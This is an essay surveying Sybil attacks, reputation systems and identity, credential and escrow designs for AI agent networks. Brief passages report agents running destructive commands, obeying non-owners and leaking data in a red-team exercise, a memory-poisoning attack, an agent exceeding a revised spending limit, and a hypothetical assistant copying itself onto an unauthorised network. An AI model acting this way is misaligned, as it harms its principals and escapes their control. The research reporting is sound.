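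In the model, this restores full cooperation except for mistakes, even among members with unequal wealth. In the probation example, it would raise a cheater's loss from 87 to 190 without placing any burden on newcomers. However, a person can still obtain several names by borrowing other people's real identities. A broad arena makes a bad reputation affect more of a person's activities, but it also links activities they may want to keep separate, such as selling sex toys and children's toys. The scheme also needs an issuer, because the intermediary has to recognise when the same person applies twice, though the issuer learns very little about the people it serves. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the role and auditing the winner.

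### Why strangers cannot prove that they are distinct

In that model, each member uses only one name at a time. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether a member can verify that two names in use at the same time belong to different parties. He was thinking of networks in which strangers' computers store copies of one another's files. Storing five copies of a file gives little protection if one party runs all five computers.

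In Douceur's model, members know one another only through messages. Conditions are otherwise favorable, since every message arrives and cryptography prevents anyone from using another member's name. Without an issuer of identities, a member can learn whether a newcomer is distinct only by testing the newcomer or by relying on members it has already accepted.

A direct test has to require something that one party could not do twice. Members might ask every name to solve a computational puzzle or store a large block of random data. But the weakest honest member must be able to pass, so a party with 1,000 times that member's capacity can pass 1,000 times. Members also have to test all names at the same time. If a puzzle takes a cheap computer one second and members test newcomers as they arrive, that computer can pass the test for 86,400 different names in a day.

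Storage is a partial exception, because members can keep asking for random excerpts of the stored data and drop any name that fails to produce them. But a test that one party cannot pass under two names must fill most of an honest member's storage, and continuing the test leaves that member little room for anything else.

Vouching has the same problems. Suppose a newcomer needs five accepted names to vouch for it. Once a party has five accepted names, it can use them to vouch for as many others as it likes, whether it got them with five ordinary computers or one powerful one. In the translation market, the firm that owned seven of the ten agents could admit new agents without asking anyone else.

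Honest members can also be misled if they do not coordinate when they test new names. Suppose a network has 1,000 honest members and accepts any name that ten members vouch for. One weak computer can divide the members into 100 groups of ten and pass each group's test at a different time under a different name, which gives it 100 accepted names. If the network was designed to survive when a third of its names are hostile, it can now survive only when at most one party in 300 is hostile.

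Douceur describes his proofs as nearly trivial, but the results matter because the conditions for escaping them are hard to meet. All parties would need nearly equal resources, and all members would have to test all names at the same time. Where members rely on vouching, a name would also need more vouchers than there are faulty or hostile parties in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later categorised 90 papers and found no general solution, and resource tests were still the most common proposal.

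An issuer does not have to be an explicit certification agency. CFS, a shared storage system, identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on ICANN, which oversees how those addresses are allocated. Douceur warned that networks which rely on an issuer in this way can lose it through an unrelated change. A proposed privacy feature of the internet's newer addressing system would have removed much of the central allocation that CFS needed.

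The proofs don't rule out systems in which each name requires resources. If tests are simultaneous, a party with 1,000 times the minimum resources can get only about 1,000 names. A network could give members influence in proportion to the resources they commit, so that they gain nothing by dividing those resources among many names. This would stop Sybil attacks by parties with few resources, but an attacker with large resources could still gain a great deal of influence.

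An attacker can also divide a deposit among several names. With 100 units on deposit, it could attack under a name holding 10 and keep the other 90 under names that nobody connects with it. Chitra, Penna and Schneider (2025), in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, analyse such attacks in systems where blockchain operators pledge the same deposit to additional services. They distinguish between attacks that shield some of the attacker's names from confiscation and attacks in which several of its names take part. They identify conditions under which particular confiscation rules deter each kind, but prove that no rule can prevent both.

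### Copying a whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that if a network cannot prevent members from creating extra names, a large class of scoring rules, called symmetric rules, cannot make those names useless. These rules score each member using the pattern of who trusts whom. A rule is symmetric if relabelling the members does not change the scores, so only a member's place in the pattern counts. Adding up positive ratings is symmetric, and so is PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them.

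Imagine a network with four members. B, C and D trust A, A trusts B, and nobody trusts C or D. Any sensible rule ranks A above D.

D now creates four new members, A′, B′, C′ and D′, and makes them trust one another in the same pattern as the original four. The network then has two identical halves with no links between them. The links alone give no way to tell the two halves apart, so a symmetric rule has to give A′ the same score as A. D used to rank last and now controls a member tied for first, without having persuaded A, B or C to trust any of the new members.

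The same attack works on any network and any symmetric rule, unless the rule always ranks everybody equally. A more sophisticated formula does not help, because the copy reproduces whatever pattern the formula rewards. The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule is safe even if an attacker can add only one extra member. An issuer that limited everybody to two names would therefore not restore the guarantee.

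The theorem does not apply if members compute scores from their own position in the network. Suppose C starts from itself and follows trust links outward. C trusts A, and A trusts B, so both receive a positive score. No chain of trust leads from C to A′, so A′ receives nothing, however many copies D makes. D would have to win the trust of C, A or B to get any of its members a score from C.

Such a rule is asymmetric because it treats the evaluator's own links differently from everybody else's. Loiseau reports that one rule of this kind, which measures how much trust can flow from the evaluator to each member, stops attackers from raising their scores with extra names. Attackers can still rise in the ranking by no longer passing trust on to somebody else, which lowers that person's score. A second rule, PathRank, prevents both by relying on the best single chain of trust. Anyone the evaluator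 can reach only through the attacker already ranks no higher than the attacker, so the attacker gains nothing by cutting them off.

With unequal trust, a newcomer who does not yet trust anyone cannot score anyone, and two evaluators may reach opposite conclusions about the same seller. The hopeful view depended on strangers shunning the same offenders, which is harder without a common score. A network could compute every score starting from a few founding members, but those founders would have much of the influence that an issuer has.

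An accurate score can also fail to prevent abuse if members can exchange their standing for services. In a file-sharing network, members earn the right to download by uploading for others. A trusted member could vouch for several of its own fake identities, which would then download from everyone without uploading anything. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) concludes that resisting the more damaging attacks in such systems requires stronger conditions than Cheng and Friedman set. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) addresses a different problem, that a ranking designed to resist manipulation may be less faithful to the links honest members created.

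Cheng and Friedman's theorem concerns the worst case. Traupman, a computer scientist who built on it, described symmetric systems as "theoretically vulnerable", and the qualification is fair because the theorem proves that a successful attack exists, but not that it would take few resources or go unnoticed. A perfect duplicate of the whole membership would look odd to anyone who inspected it. The theorem also covers only rules that use trust links alone. A network that also takes into account deposits, or which members have met in person, uses information that an attacker cannot copy without spending money or effort.

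Some reputation systems come with guarantees against hostile users. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano 2014) proposed a protocol that lets honest users interact reliably and limits the damage each malicious user can do. The 2016 version describes the assumptions behind its guarantee as "extremely pessimistic". Manipulation alone therefore does not defeat reputation. But a limit on the damage per user protects a community only if the number of hostile users is also limited. If a party can take 5 units under each name before others learn to avoid that name, it can take 5,000 with 1,000 free names.

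## The view that an identity system must come first

People who hold the third view accept that reputation fails when members can take new names at will, so they want an issuer to tie members to principals or limit how many members each principal can have. Gossip, ratings and exclusion could then enforce the network's norms.

Human societies established identity systems when trade spread beyond the village, according to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025). In the 4th century BC, the Qin dynasty imposed legal surnames on its people to make them easier to tax and conscript. Athens registered its citizens by village, and only citizens could own land or enforce a contract in court. Today, a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, and even private credit rating agencies could not function without legally defined identities. AI agents have no equivalent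 registers, and Hadfield and Koh consider it essential to build them.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the task to road safety, which depends on traffic lights as well as driver training. They want a way to link an agent's actions to a person or company, as a registry links a car to a driver. Strangers would be more willing to deal with an agent if they could seek compensation afterwards, and it would be harder for one party to pose as many. As an example of such posing, they cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

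David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, gives a different argument for identity in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He expects humans to be too slow to police advanced AI systems, so he wants the systems to police one another, as rival lawyers and companies do. They would earn rewards such as extra processing power for exposing misconduct. But if software can split and copy itself at will, there is no particular system to accuse, so Brin argues that each AI needs what the novelist Vernor Vinge called a true name. He writes, "I don't know that it will work," but he is closer to the hopeful view than the others are, since he adds only this one precondition and leaves enforcement to the members.

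The proposed identity systems prove different things. A lasting key proves that a member is the same one as before. A personhood credential proves that a distinct but unnamed human is behind the member, and a delegation credential proves that a given principal authorised it. Registration connects the member to a principal who is legally liable for it.

### Lasting keys

A lasting key needs no issuer. The agent's operator generates two mathematically linked numbers, keeps one as the private key and publishes the other, the public key, as the agent's name. To prove the name is its own, the agent signs a fresh message with the private key. The other party checks the signature against the public key, and the check succeeds only if the signature was made with the matching private key. An agent that signs with the same key next month can continue its old record, and an impersonator would need the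 private key to do so.

The weak point of these keys is revocation, because nobody issued them and so nobody can cancel them for everyone. The holder can publish a signed notice that a key is no longer valid, but a thief who has the key could do the same. A member with a bad record can stop using its key and generate another. Keys therefore provide a persistent identity only for members that want others to recognise them.

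Some designs tie the key to something scarcer. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes DNSid, which would link an agent's lasting identity to an internet domain name. The owner could presumably replace a lost key and keep the name. Brin distrusts any identity that consists only of a code, because he expects future AI systems to forge it. He would require each advanced AI to keep a "Soul Kernel" in the memory of one particular computer, while the rest of the program could run anywhere. Customers and rivals could query the kernel to confirm whom they were dealing with, and would refuse to do business if it did not respond. Less capable programs would need a system with a kernel to vouch for them.

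Domain names and computers both cost money, which discourages casual cheats. But a party that can afford 1,000 computers could keep 1,000 kernels, and Douceur's argument about resource tests applies again.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a modern form of Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier. The issuer checks that an applicant is human and has not enrolled before. The issuer may rely on state documents, or on a phone number or bank card that someone else issued after checking such documents. World, a company that offers such a credential, scans the applicant's iris.

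To join a network, the holder proves cryptographically that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The holder's device can also derive a pseudonym from the credential and the network's name. The pseudonym stays the same within a network, but nobody can match it to the holder's pseudonyms elsewhere. The network checks the proof and whether the pseudonym already has an account. A person who applies twice produces the same pseudonym, so the network refuses the second application.

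A network can permanently ban someone without learning who they are. Lost credentials are a harder problem for the issuer. If replacements produced new pseudonyms, banned cheats would report their credentials lost to get back in. The issuer therefore has to restore the old pseudonyms or strictly limit replacements.

In March 2026 World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets verified people pass their proof of verification to AI agents. World says a website can then learn that a unique human is behind an agent without learning who it is, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. This would stop one person from posing as many, provided the website counts humans rather than agents, but it would not identify anyone for a victim to sue.

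### Delegation credentials

Many people already delegate access when they let an app read their calendar without giving it their password. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0, and a companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds information about who the user is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by South and colleagues that extends both standards to agents and translates permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that an auditor can check.

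In the translation market, a buyer would log in to an account provider and ask it to authorise an agent. The provider would issue a signed token stating that the agent may order translations for the buyer's account, at up to 500 units each, until Friday. The agent would present the token with each order, and the seller would check the provider's signature, the limit and the expiry date. The buyer could cancel the token at any time.

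Cancelling an agent's authority works only if the agent learns of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, gives the example of a purchasing agent authorised to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller belongs to another organisation, and the buyer's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the deal would have prevented the error.

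A delegation credential may also leave the principal unknown, since a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). How well the credential distinguishes one principal from another then depends on the account provider. If the provider opens an account for anyone with an email address, the "principal" is just another easily created name. Chan and colleagues add that an ordinary OAuth token works at only one service, so it cannot connect an agent's conduct across services or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

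### Registration with a liable principal

In August 2026 a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators designed a system in which every registered agent can be traced to somebody legally responsible (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). An agent's principal registers it with an independent registry, which issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". The registry also keeps a profile that lists the agent's underlying models, its principal and what it is authorized to do.

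The agent shows its identifier as a car shows a licence plate. The other party can ignore it, confirm with the registry that it exists, or ask for parts of the profile. A bank might ask for most of the profile before a large transfer, while a seller of cheap translations might not ask for any of it. The principal's name can stay with a neutral escrow holder, who releases it through legal process if the agent causes harm.

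A registry that answers live queries can also report that it has withdrawn an identifier. Withdrawals are much harder to communicate when agents carry credentials that others check independently. Reid and colleagues note that nobody can reliably announce a withdrawal without a central provider in contact with every possible checker. Current systems use short-lived credentials and reissue them often, which works poorly for long-running agents.

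The law would have to decide what the registered principal is liable for. Hadfield and Koh observe that legal systems rarely hold people liable for acts they could not foresee or control, and that principals usually answer only for acts within an agent's authority. If an owner tells an agent to "go make $1 million", it is hard to tell what the owner authorised. Alternatively, the law could make the agent itself a legal person with assets that a court can seize. Hadfield and Koh also ask how long records should last. Permanent records may sustain cooperation, but they can exclude an agent forever because of one accident, or steer all business towards a few agents with long histories.

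The three failures in the translation market show how much the designs differ.

| Credential | One firm runs seven of the ten agents | A cheat returns under a new name | The cheat's owner is leaving the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting key | Buyers see seven valid keys | Buyers see a new valid key | No deterrent |
| Personhood credential | Buyers see one human, unless the firm uses seven employees | The old ban still applies | No deterrent |
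| Delegation credential | Depends on whether the provider limits accounts | Depends on whether the provider limits accounts | Victims may learn whom to pursue |
| Registration | Buyers see one principal, if the registry lets them compare | The registry can connect the names | Victims can sue |

Registration covers the most but also requires the most from issuers and courts. Each design assumes that whoever uses an identity is its rightful holder, although people can steal, rent or lend identities.

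### Many endorsements from one principal

Reid and colleagues describe a Sybil attack that identity infrastructure should defeat. An agent looks up an unfamiliar seller in a shared reputation pool and finds many satisfied customers, but the seller registered all of them itself.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of linking members to principals. Suppose the pool holds 60 endorsements and 4 complaints, so 94% of the reports are favourable. The registry finds that 54 of the endorsers belong to the seller's own principal and the other 6 are agents run by a single customer. The complaints come from four separate principals.

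| Method of counting | Favourable | Unfavourable | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent counts | 60 | 4 | 94% |
| Every principal counts once | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| The seller's principal does not count | 1 | 4 | 20% |

The framework recommends disregarding endorsements that all trace back to one principal. This is clearly right for the seller's 54, since a buyer learns nothing from self-praise. But the customer with six agents is a separate party with real experience, so it seems better to count its opinion once. This still loses information, because a customer that bought 600 translations has the same weight as one that bought a single page.

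Somebody has to compare the principals, and this conflicts with the privacy measures. In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same agent, so that they cannot combine what they know about it. But then two buyers cannot tell whether the same seller cheated them both, and neither can use the other's blacklist. The registry could do the matching for them, for example by reporting that 54 endorsers share the seller's principal, without naming the principal. The buyers' gossip would then depend on the registry's answers.

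### Why agents cannot each have one credential

Issuing one credential per human works because each human has one body. But an agent consists of files, and its operator can copy them in seconds, along with any key stored there.

If an operator makes 1,000 copies of an agent and they share a credential, they appear on the network as one member doing 1,000 things at once. When one copy misbehaves, a ban also stops the other 999, which may be doing unrelated and honest work. If every copy gets its own credential, credentials become as easy to get as copies are to make, so they no longer limit how many members one operator can control. A person with AgentKit could presumably attach the same proof of personhood to all 1,000 copies, and a forum that gave every "human-backed" agent a vote would give that person 1,000 votes. To prevent this, the forum would have to give each human one vote, however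 many agents that human runs.

Networks may still need to tell the copies apart, for instance to find which one malfunctioned. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the company running a system assign identifiers to "instances", each roughly one user's chat session. A session saved and reopened would keep its identifier. If the user continues the conversation in two directions, each branch would get a new identifier with a link to the original. An agent built from several others would get an identifier with links to its parts. If an agent started sub-agents to make scam calls, investigators could follow the links from a call to the original agent and its user.

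Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the links are easy to avoid. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session, or combine two agents in a program on a private computer where neither company can see the combination. Any scheme must also handle agent lifetimes that Hadfield and colleagues put at anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A household assistant offers to speed up the internet connection and starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many took part.

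They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an agent's actions to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identity is enough to combine the 54 endorsements. They argue that the law will also need thick identity, because owners will not supervise their agents closely and penalizing the wrong AI deters nothing.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. An AI needs the company's digital certificate to act on the company's behalf, so every valid act can be traced to the owners. The company also holds the money and computing power its AI managers need, which gives them a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Companies whose managers choose badly lose their resources and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect this process to produce stable units that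 can be punished, but they base this prediction on reasoning about incentives, not on experience with working A-corps.

### Standards and deployments in late 2026

Standard formats for decentralised names and for signed claims about their holders were mature by August 2026, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials. No reputation system in use had the identity infrastructure they consider necessary to resist Sybil attacks. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale, and nine months later Hadfield and colleagues still called such efforts early-stage.

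The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, was still discussing basic questions. At its 127th meeting, in San Francisco, the groups responsible for OAuth and for the identity of running software held a joint session. Flanagan, who wrote about the meeting on 1 December, says existing standards have not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. Another session dealt with tracing delegation between agents. Constantin reported that the developers of DNSid had submitted their design to the task force by July.

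*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 13 Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents, of which 2 had reached final status. Developers often deploy drafts, though, so the number of final standards understates use.

Payment companies had gone further. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026, allowing customers of two banks to authorise an agent to buy things with their cards. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank could all recognise that an agent had made the purchase. Visa and Stripe introduced similar services. These companies had a large advantage over an open network because banks had already checked the cardholders' identities.

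Legislators have begun to consider treating agents as legal persons. Hadfield and colleagues report that a bill before Argentina's Congress would create companies similar to A-corps, and that Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July.

### Privacy and the power of issuers

Identified agents could reveal more about people than web browsing does. Flanagan imagines a user who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets the user to a job interview without the user's employer finding out. A record of visits to airline websites would reveal little of this, but services that could link the agent's activities to one another and to the user might learn all of it. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity can endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and reduce the expression of new ideas.

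Supporters reply that linking an agent to a principal does not require publishing the principal's name. Escrow and selective disclosure can hide the name from ordinary counterparties, and networks can reserve identity checks for consequential acts. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring IDs for large financial transactions and for services that contact humans, while exempting much other activity. This answers only part of the objection, because somebody still holds a list of names that a thief could steal or a government could demand. Chan and colleagues also warn that once IDs exist, there may be pressure to attach more information to them.

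An issuer also has power over who can take part and whom others believe. A corrupt one could enrol people who do not exist, and every network that relied on it would count them as real. Careless issuers do damage too. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, sold certificates for websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, apparently because untrustworthy sites had more reason to buy a certificate. They suggest oversight of certifiers and public information about how they work.

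Competition between issuers would limit the power of each, but it would weaken the guarantee that a person holds only one personhood credential. If five issuers each enrol a person once, that person can hold five credentials. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their lists, but that would recreate the central database that competition was meant to avoid. Brin would rather have no central agency and rely on rival AI systems to expose one another, but those systems would still have to decide whose confirmation of a kernel to believe.

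### People without papers and agents without issuers

Registers have long left people out. Athenian citizenship, which gave access to the courts, was open only to men with two Athenian parents. A credential that requires state documents, a phone contract or a bank card excludes people who have none of them. An iris scan avoids the paperwork, but people need a scanner nearby and must be willing to give a company their biometric data. People who run agents on their own computers might also have to use a commercial provider, because nobody else would issue their agents an ID.

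Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs but limit how much those agents can do. This is fairer than excluding them, though it resembles the poor treatment that newcomers must accept in Friedman and Resnick's model. Unlike those newcomers, who eventually become veterans, someone who cannot get a credential stays under the limits permanently.

Partial adoption is a problem for the network as a whole because identity checks reach only the agents whose operators choose to take part. Reid and colleagues note that a commercial platform can issue IDs to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to anyone else's. Brin replies that adoption does not have to wait for legislation, because people and AI systems can refuse to deal with anyone who does not verify, and refusals can spread faster than regulation. A buyer who insists on registered sellers gets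 some protection immediately, even if most sellers have not registered.

Supporters often cite the history of secure websites as evidence that this can work. Browsers began to warn users about sites without a certificate, and Let's Encrypt issued certificates free and automatically, until nearly every site had one. Both papers by Chan and colleagues make this comparison, and Reid and colleagues call Let's Encrypt the closest analogue to the issuer that agents lack.

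The comparison with website certificates holds for lasting keys but much less well for distinctness. A website certificate proves control of a domain, and one person may obtain certificates for a thousand domains. Let's Encrypt could therefore issue them without asking who the applicants were. An issuer that guarantees distinct principals has to check each applicant against all the others, which is slower, costs more and collects personal data. Stricter checks may also drive agents elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent shut out of ordinary finance might turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no identity layer.

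## The view that networks should constrain actions instead of judging members

Even a perfect issuer of identities could not ensure that an agent stays the same. A registry could confirm which company owns a translation agent, and the company could replace the agent's language model with a cheaper one that same night. This is one reason Hu and colleagues believe reputation cannot govern language-model agents, even if the network checks identities. They want networks to limit what agents can do, so that it matters less who the agents are.

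### Eight preconditions and four reasons they fail

People meet most of the conditions for reputation by default. A person has one body, remembers being shunned, dislikes it, and cannot easily take on a new identity. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions and argue that language-model agents meet none of them.

| Precondition | Meaning | What undermines it in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The same party stays behind the name | Swappable parts, easy copying |
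| Costly identity | A new identity takes money or effort | Swappable parts, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | The party goes on acting much as it did | Changeable persona, swappable parts |
| Repeated dealings | Others meet the same party again | Changeable persona, swappable parts |
| Informative behaviour | Visible conduct helps predict later conduct | Changeable persona, swappable parts |
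| Memory | The party remembers what happened to it | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A penalty changes what the party does | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Social learning | Members learn from penalties on others | Detachable memory, easy copying |

An agent consists of a language model, written instructions, tools, a memory store and a program that coordinates them. Its operator can replace any of these parts, and no single part determines how the agent behaves. After several replacements, there may be no definite answer to whether it is still the same agent.

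The persona can change because one model can play many characters. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. They also cite work in which therapy-style and philosophical conversations made a model drift from its trained character about seven times as fast.

An agent's memory can be separated from its model because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change while it is in use. The agent's record of a penalty is text that the operator can edit or delete. If its instructions mention a past punishment, the agent may write contritely until somebody clears them. Outsiders can also plant false memories, and one attack that used only ordinary queries succeeded 98.2% of the time.

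An operator can delete a punished agent and start an identical one within seconds. Hu and colleagues overstate what theory shows about this problem. They say Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when names are free, but that paper shows that newcomers' dues can sustain quite a lot of cooperation. They also say that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for agents, although Cheng and Friedman's theorem rules out only symmetric ones. An issuer that limited names would make copying much less useful for escaping a bad record, but it would not stop operators from changing an agent's parts, persona or memory.

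### The container and the configuration

The argument's central distinction is between a container and a configuration. The container is what carries the name, such as a blockchain address or a registered account. The configuration is the model, instructions, tool permissions and memory that determine behaviour. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* gives each agent a lasting identifier that points to a registration file. An operator can replace the software behind that identifier and keep the ratings.

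Hu and colleagues describe three ways to exploit the gap. An operator can change an agent's configuration while keeping its name, whitewash a bad record, or copy a trusted agent's behaviour and run a modified version that benefits from the resemblance. The first can happen without bad intent, since companies routinely update the models behind their services without notice.

Experiments support the claim that behaviour depends on the configuration. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) took twenty pairs of agents and transplanted either the persona or the memory of one into the other. Each kind of transplant moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found that keeping the persona text in an agent's context was not enough to preserve the persona, which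 also depended on the surrounding software and the conversation history. A registry that recorded only an agent's model and instructions would therefore miss part of what determines its behaviour.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view, that an agent can remain the same when its model changes. It defines the agent by its identity, memory and executable code, and sets rules for who may authorise a successor. These criteria give a definite answer about whether the agent is the same one, but they concern lineage and authority, so an agent could meet them after a change of model and still translate worse than before.

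### Whether the agent has to feel the sanction

Hu and colleagues test punishment against its four traditional purposes and conclude that it serves none of them when applied to an agent. Punishment does not deter an agent that carries nothing from one session to the next, and retribution has no point against one that cannot suffer. Removing an agent achieves little when an identical copy can replace it, and an agent cannot reform through experience. Hu and colleagues also cite a survey in which 3,559 people tended to want AI systems punished while recognising that this would neither deter the systems nor give them what they deserved.

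But the operator can be deterred even if the agent feels nothing. Suppose the operator of a seller in the translation market secretly installs a model that botches every job. The seller has 30 good reviews and, as before, could expect to earn 100 units in total from honest work or 5 from each botched job. If buyers leave only when most of the seller's reviews are bad, they leave after 31 botched jobs, and the operator makes 155 units. If they count only the last ten reviews, they leave after six, and the operator makes 30. The operator then earns 70 units less than from honest work, provided the operator cannot return under another name.

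The configuration gap is a weakness, but its size depends partly on how quickly the scoring rule discounts old evidence. The model in *Tempting the Agent* requires only that somebody would lose future income, whether that is the agent or whoever controls it.

Hu and colleagues consider the objection that companies have reputations but no bodies. They reply that a company's reputation rests on people, because shareholders can lose money, executives can be prosecuted and employees can lose their jobs. This is true, but an agent that belongs to a company has the same people behind it. They also consider the success of reviews on shopping sites, and reply that manufacturers are liable for defects and their products don't change without notice after the sale.

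They agree that punishing the operator works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents and people nominally in charge take the blame for acts they barely understood or controlled. Eventually, some agents may have no principal at all, because other agents created them or their owners abandoned them without shutting them down. Hu and colleagues say networks are moving in this direction, and cite blockchain agents that control their own wallets. For now, this limits how widely an operator's reputation can work, but does not show that it fails where an operator exists.

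Their other replies concern the agent itself. If training makes models more stable, their personas may change less, but operators can still swap parts, delete memories and make copies. If future models learn continuously, they may remember penalties, but their behaviour will also keep changing. Human identity is fluid too, but nobody can copy a person, run the copies in parallel or restore the person to an earlier state.

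The transplant experiments qualify the claim about memory. If inserting another agent's memories changes an agent's conduct, a recorded penalty might change it too, as long as the operator keeps the record. The operator's control over the memory would then be a bigger obstacle than the frozen weights.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes a more direct test. After an encounter, each agent updates a description of its own reputation based on its character, its memory of the encounter and its previous reputation. Hu and colleagues accept that the system sustained cooperation, but reply that the experiment kept identities and configurations stable and excluded hostile manipulation. Reputation can work on language-model agents under those conditions, and the remaining dispute is over how often an open network can provide them.

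Hu and colleagues also draw on court cases involving dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personalities. Lawyers have proposed holding each personality responsible, treating the personalities as symptoms, or holding the body responsible for whatever any of them did, and courts have never settled on one approach. Hu and colleagues conclude that agents are a harder case because they have no body. But for many agents, the principal can be held responsible whatever configuration was running, which is roughly equivalent to holding the body responsible.

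Hu and Rong, two of the three authors, had earlier given reputation a larger role. Their 2025 paper, *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compared six bases for trust between agents and found that "no single mechanism suffices". It recommended using proofs and deposits to control high-impact actions, with reputation as an additional signal. The evidence above fits that position better than the later claim that reputation is "structurally inapplicable".

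### Binding the name to the software

Hu and colleagues propose three replacements for reputation. A network would cryptographically tie each agent's name to its configuration, monitor the agent's actions against a declared specification, and automatically restrict or stop an agent that deviated. Any change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation, so reputation would still have a role between changes.

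*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) also aims to tie a running agent to its model. It combines fingerprints of the agent's algorithm and behaviour with a cryptographic identity and a record of who is liable. With any such scheme, it is difficult to decide which changes to an agent should reset its record. A useful agent adds to its memory with almost every job, so a strict rule would reset the record constantly. If the rule ignored memory, the operator could change the agent's behaviour by editing its memories and still keep its record. Hu and colleagues list this granularity problem as unsolved. They also expect an arms race between behavioural fingerprints and agents built to evade them.

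### Narrow permissions

A simpler approach is to give an agent only the access its task requires. The patient translator described earlier diverted 100,000 units by changing a bank account number in a contract. If the buyer's payment system pays only accounts that the buyer has confirmed separately, changing the contract diverts no money. This works whether the translator is new, has an excellent record or is one of 1,000 copies.

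Hu and Rong call constraints on an agent's actions "a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it". These constraints limit damage whatever the agent intends, but they can make it less useful, and it may find a way out of its restricted environment. Somebody also has to choose the right permissions, and ordinary work often requires dangerous ones. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira reports a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. Some agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information or ran destructive commands.

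Limits on totals are harder to enforce than limits on single acts. If each agent may spend at most 500 units, a party with 1,000 agents can spend 500,000. To cap the party's spending, the network has to identify which agents belong to that party, so it must solve the problem of distinctness again.

### Escrow released on verified work

Escrow protects strangers by having a third party hold the payment until the work is done. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to use escrow on Ethereum. The buyer creates a job with a deadline and names an evaluator. Once the buyer and seller agree on a price, the buyer deposits the payment in a program on the blockchain. After the seller submits the work, only the evaluator can approve it, which pays the seller, or reject it, which refunds the buyer. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger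 a refund.

With an honest evaluator, a buyer can hire a seller with no track record and pay nothing for bad work. The seller knows the money exists and the buyer cannot withdraw it alone. But Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator "can complete or reject arbitrarily", and the standard provides no appeal. An evaluator who does nothing also hurts the seller, because the money goes back to the buyer at the deadline. The standard even lets the buyer act as evaluator, so a buyer could read a good translation, reject it and recover the payment.

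For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend choosing evaluators by reputation or requiring them to deposit a stake. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one contributor proposed combining a stake with a warm-up period and partly random assignment, so that buyers could not pick a friendly evaluator. The network then has to judge evaluators instead of sellers. This may be easier if there are far fewer evaluators than sellers, but one party could still pose as several evaluators.

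Escrow also covers only the price of the job. If an evaluator approves a fluent translation with an altered account number, the seller collects its fee and the buyer can still lose 100,000.

### Checks that anyone can repeat

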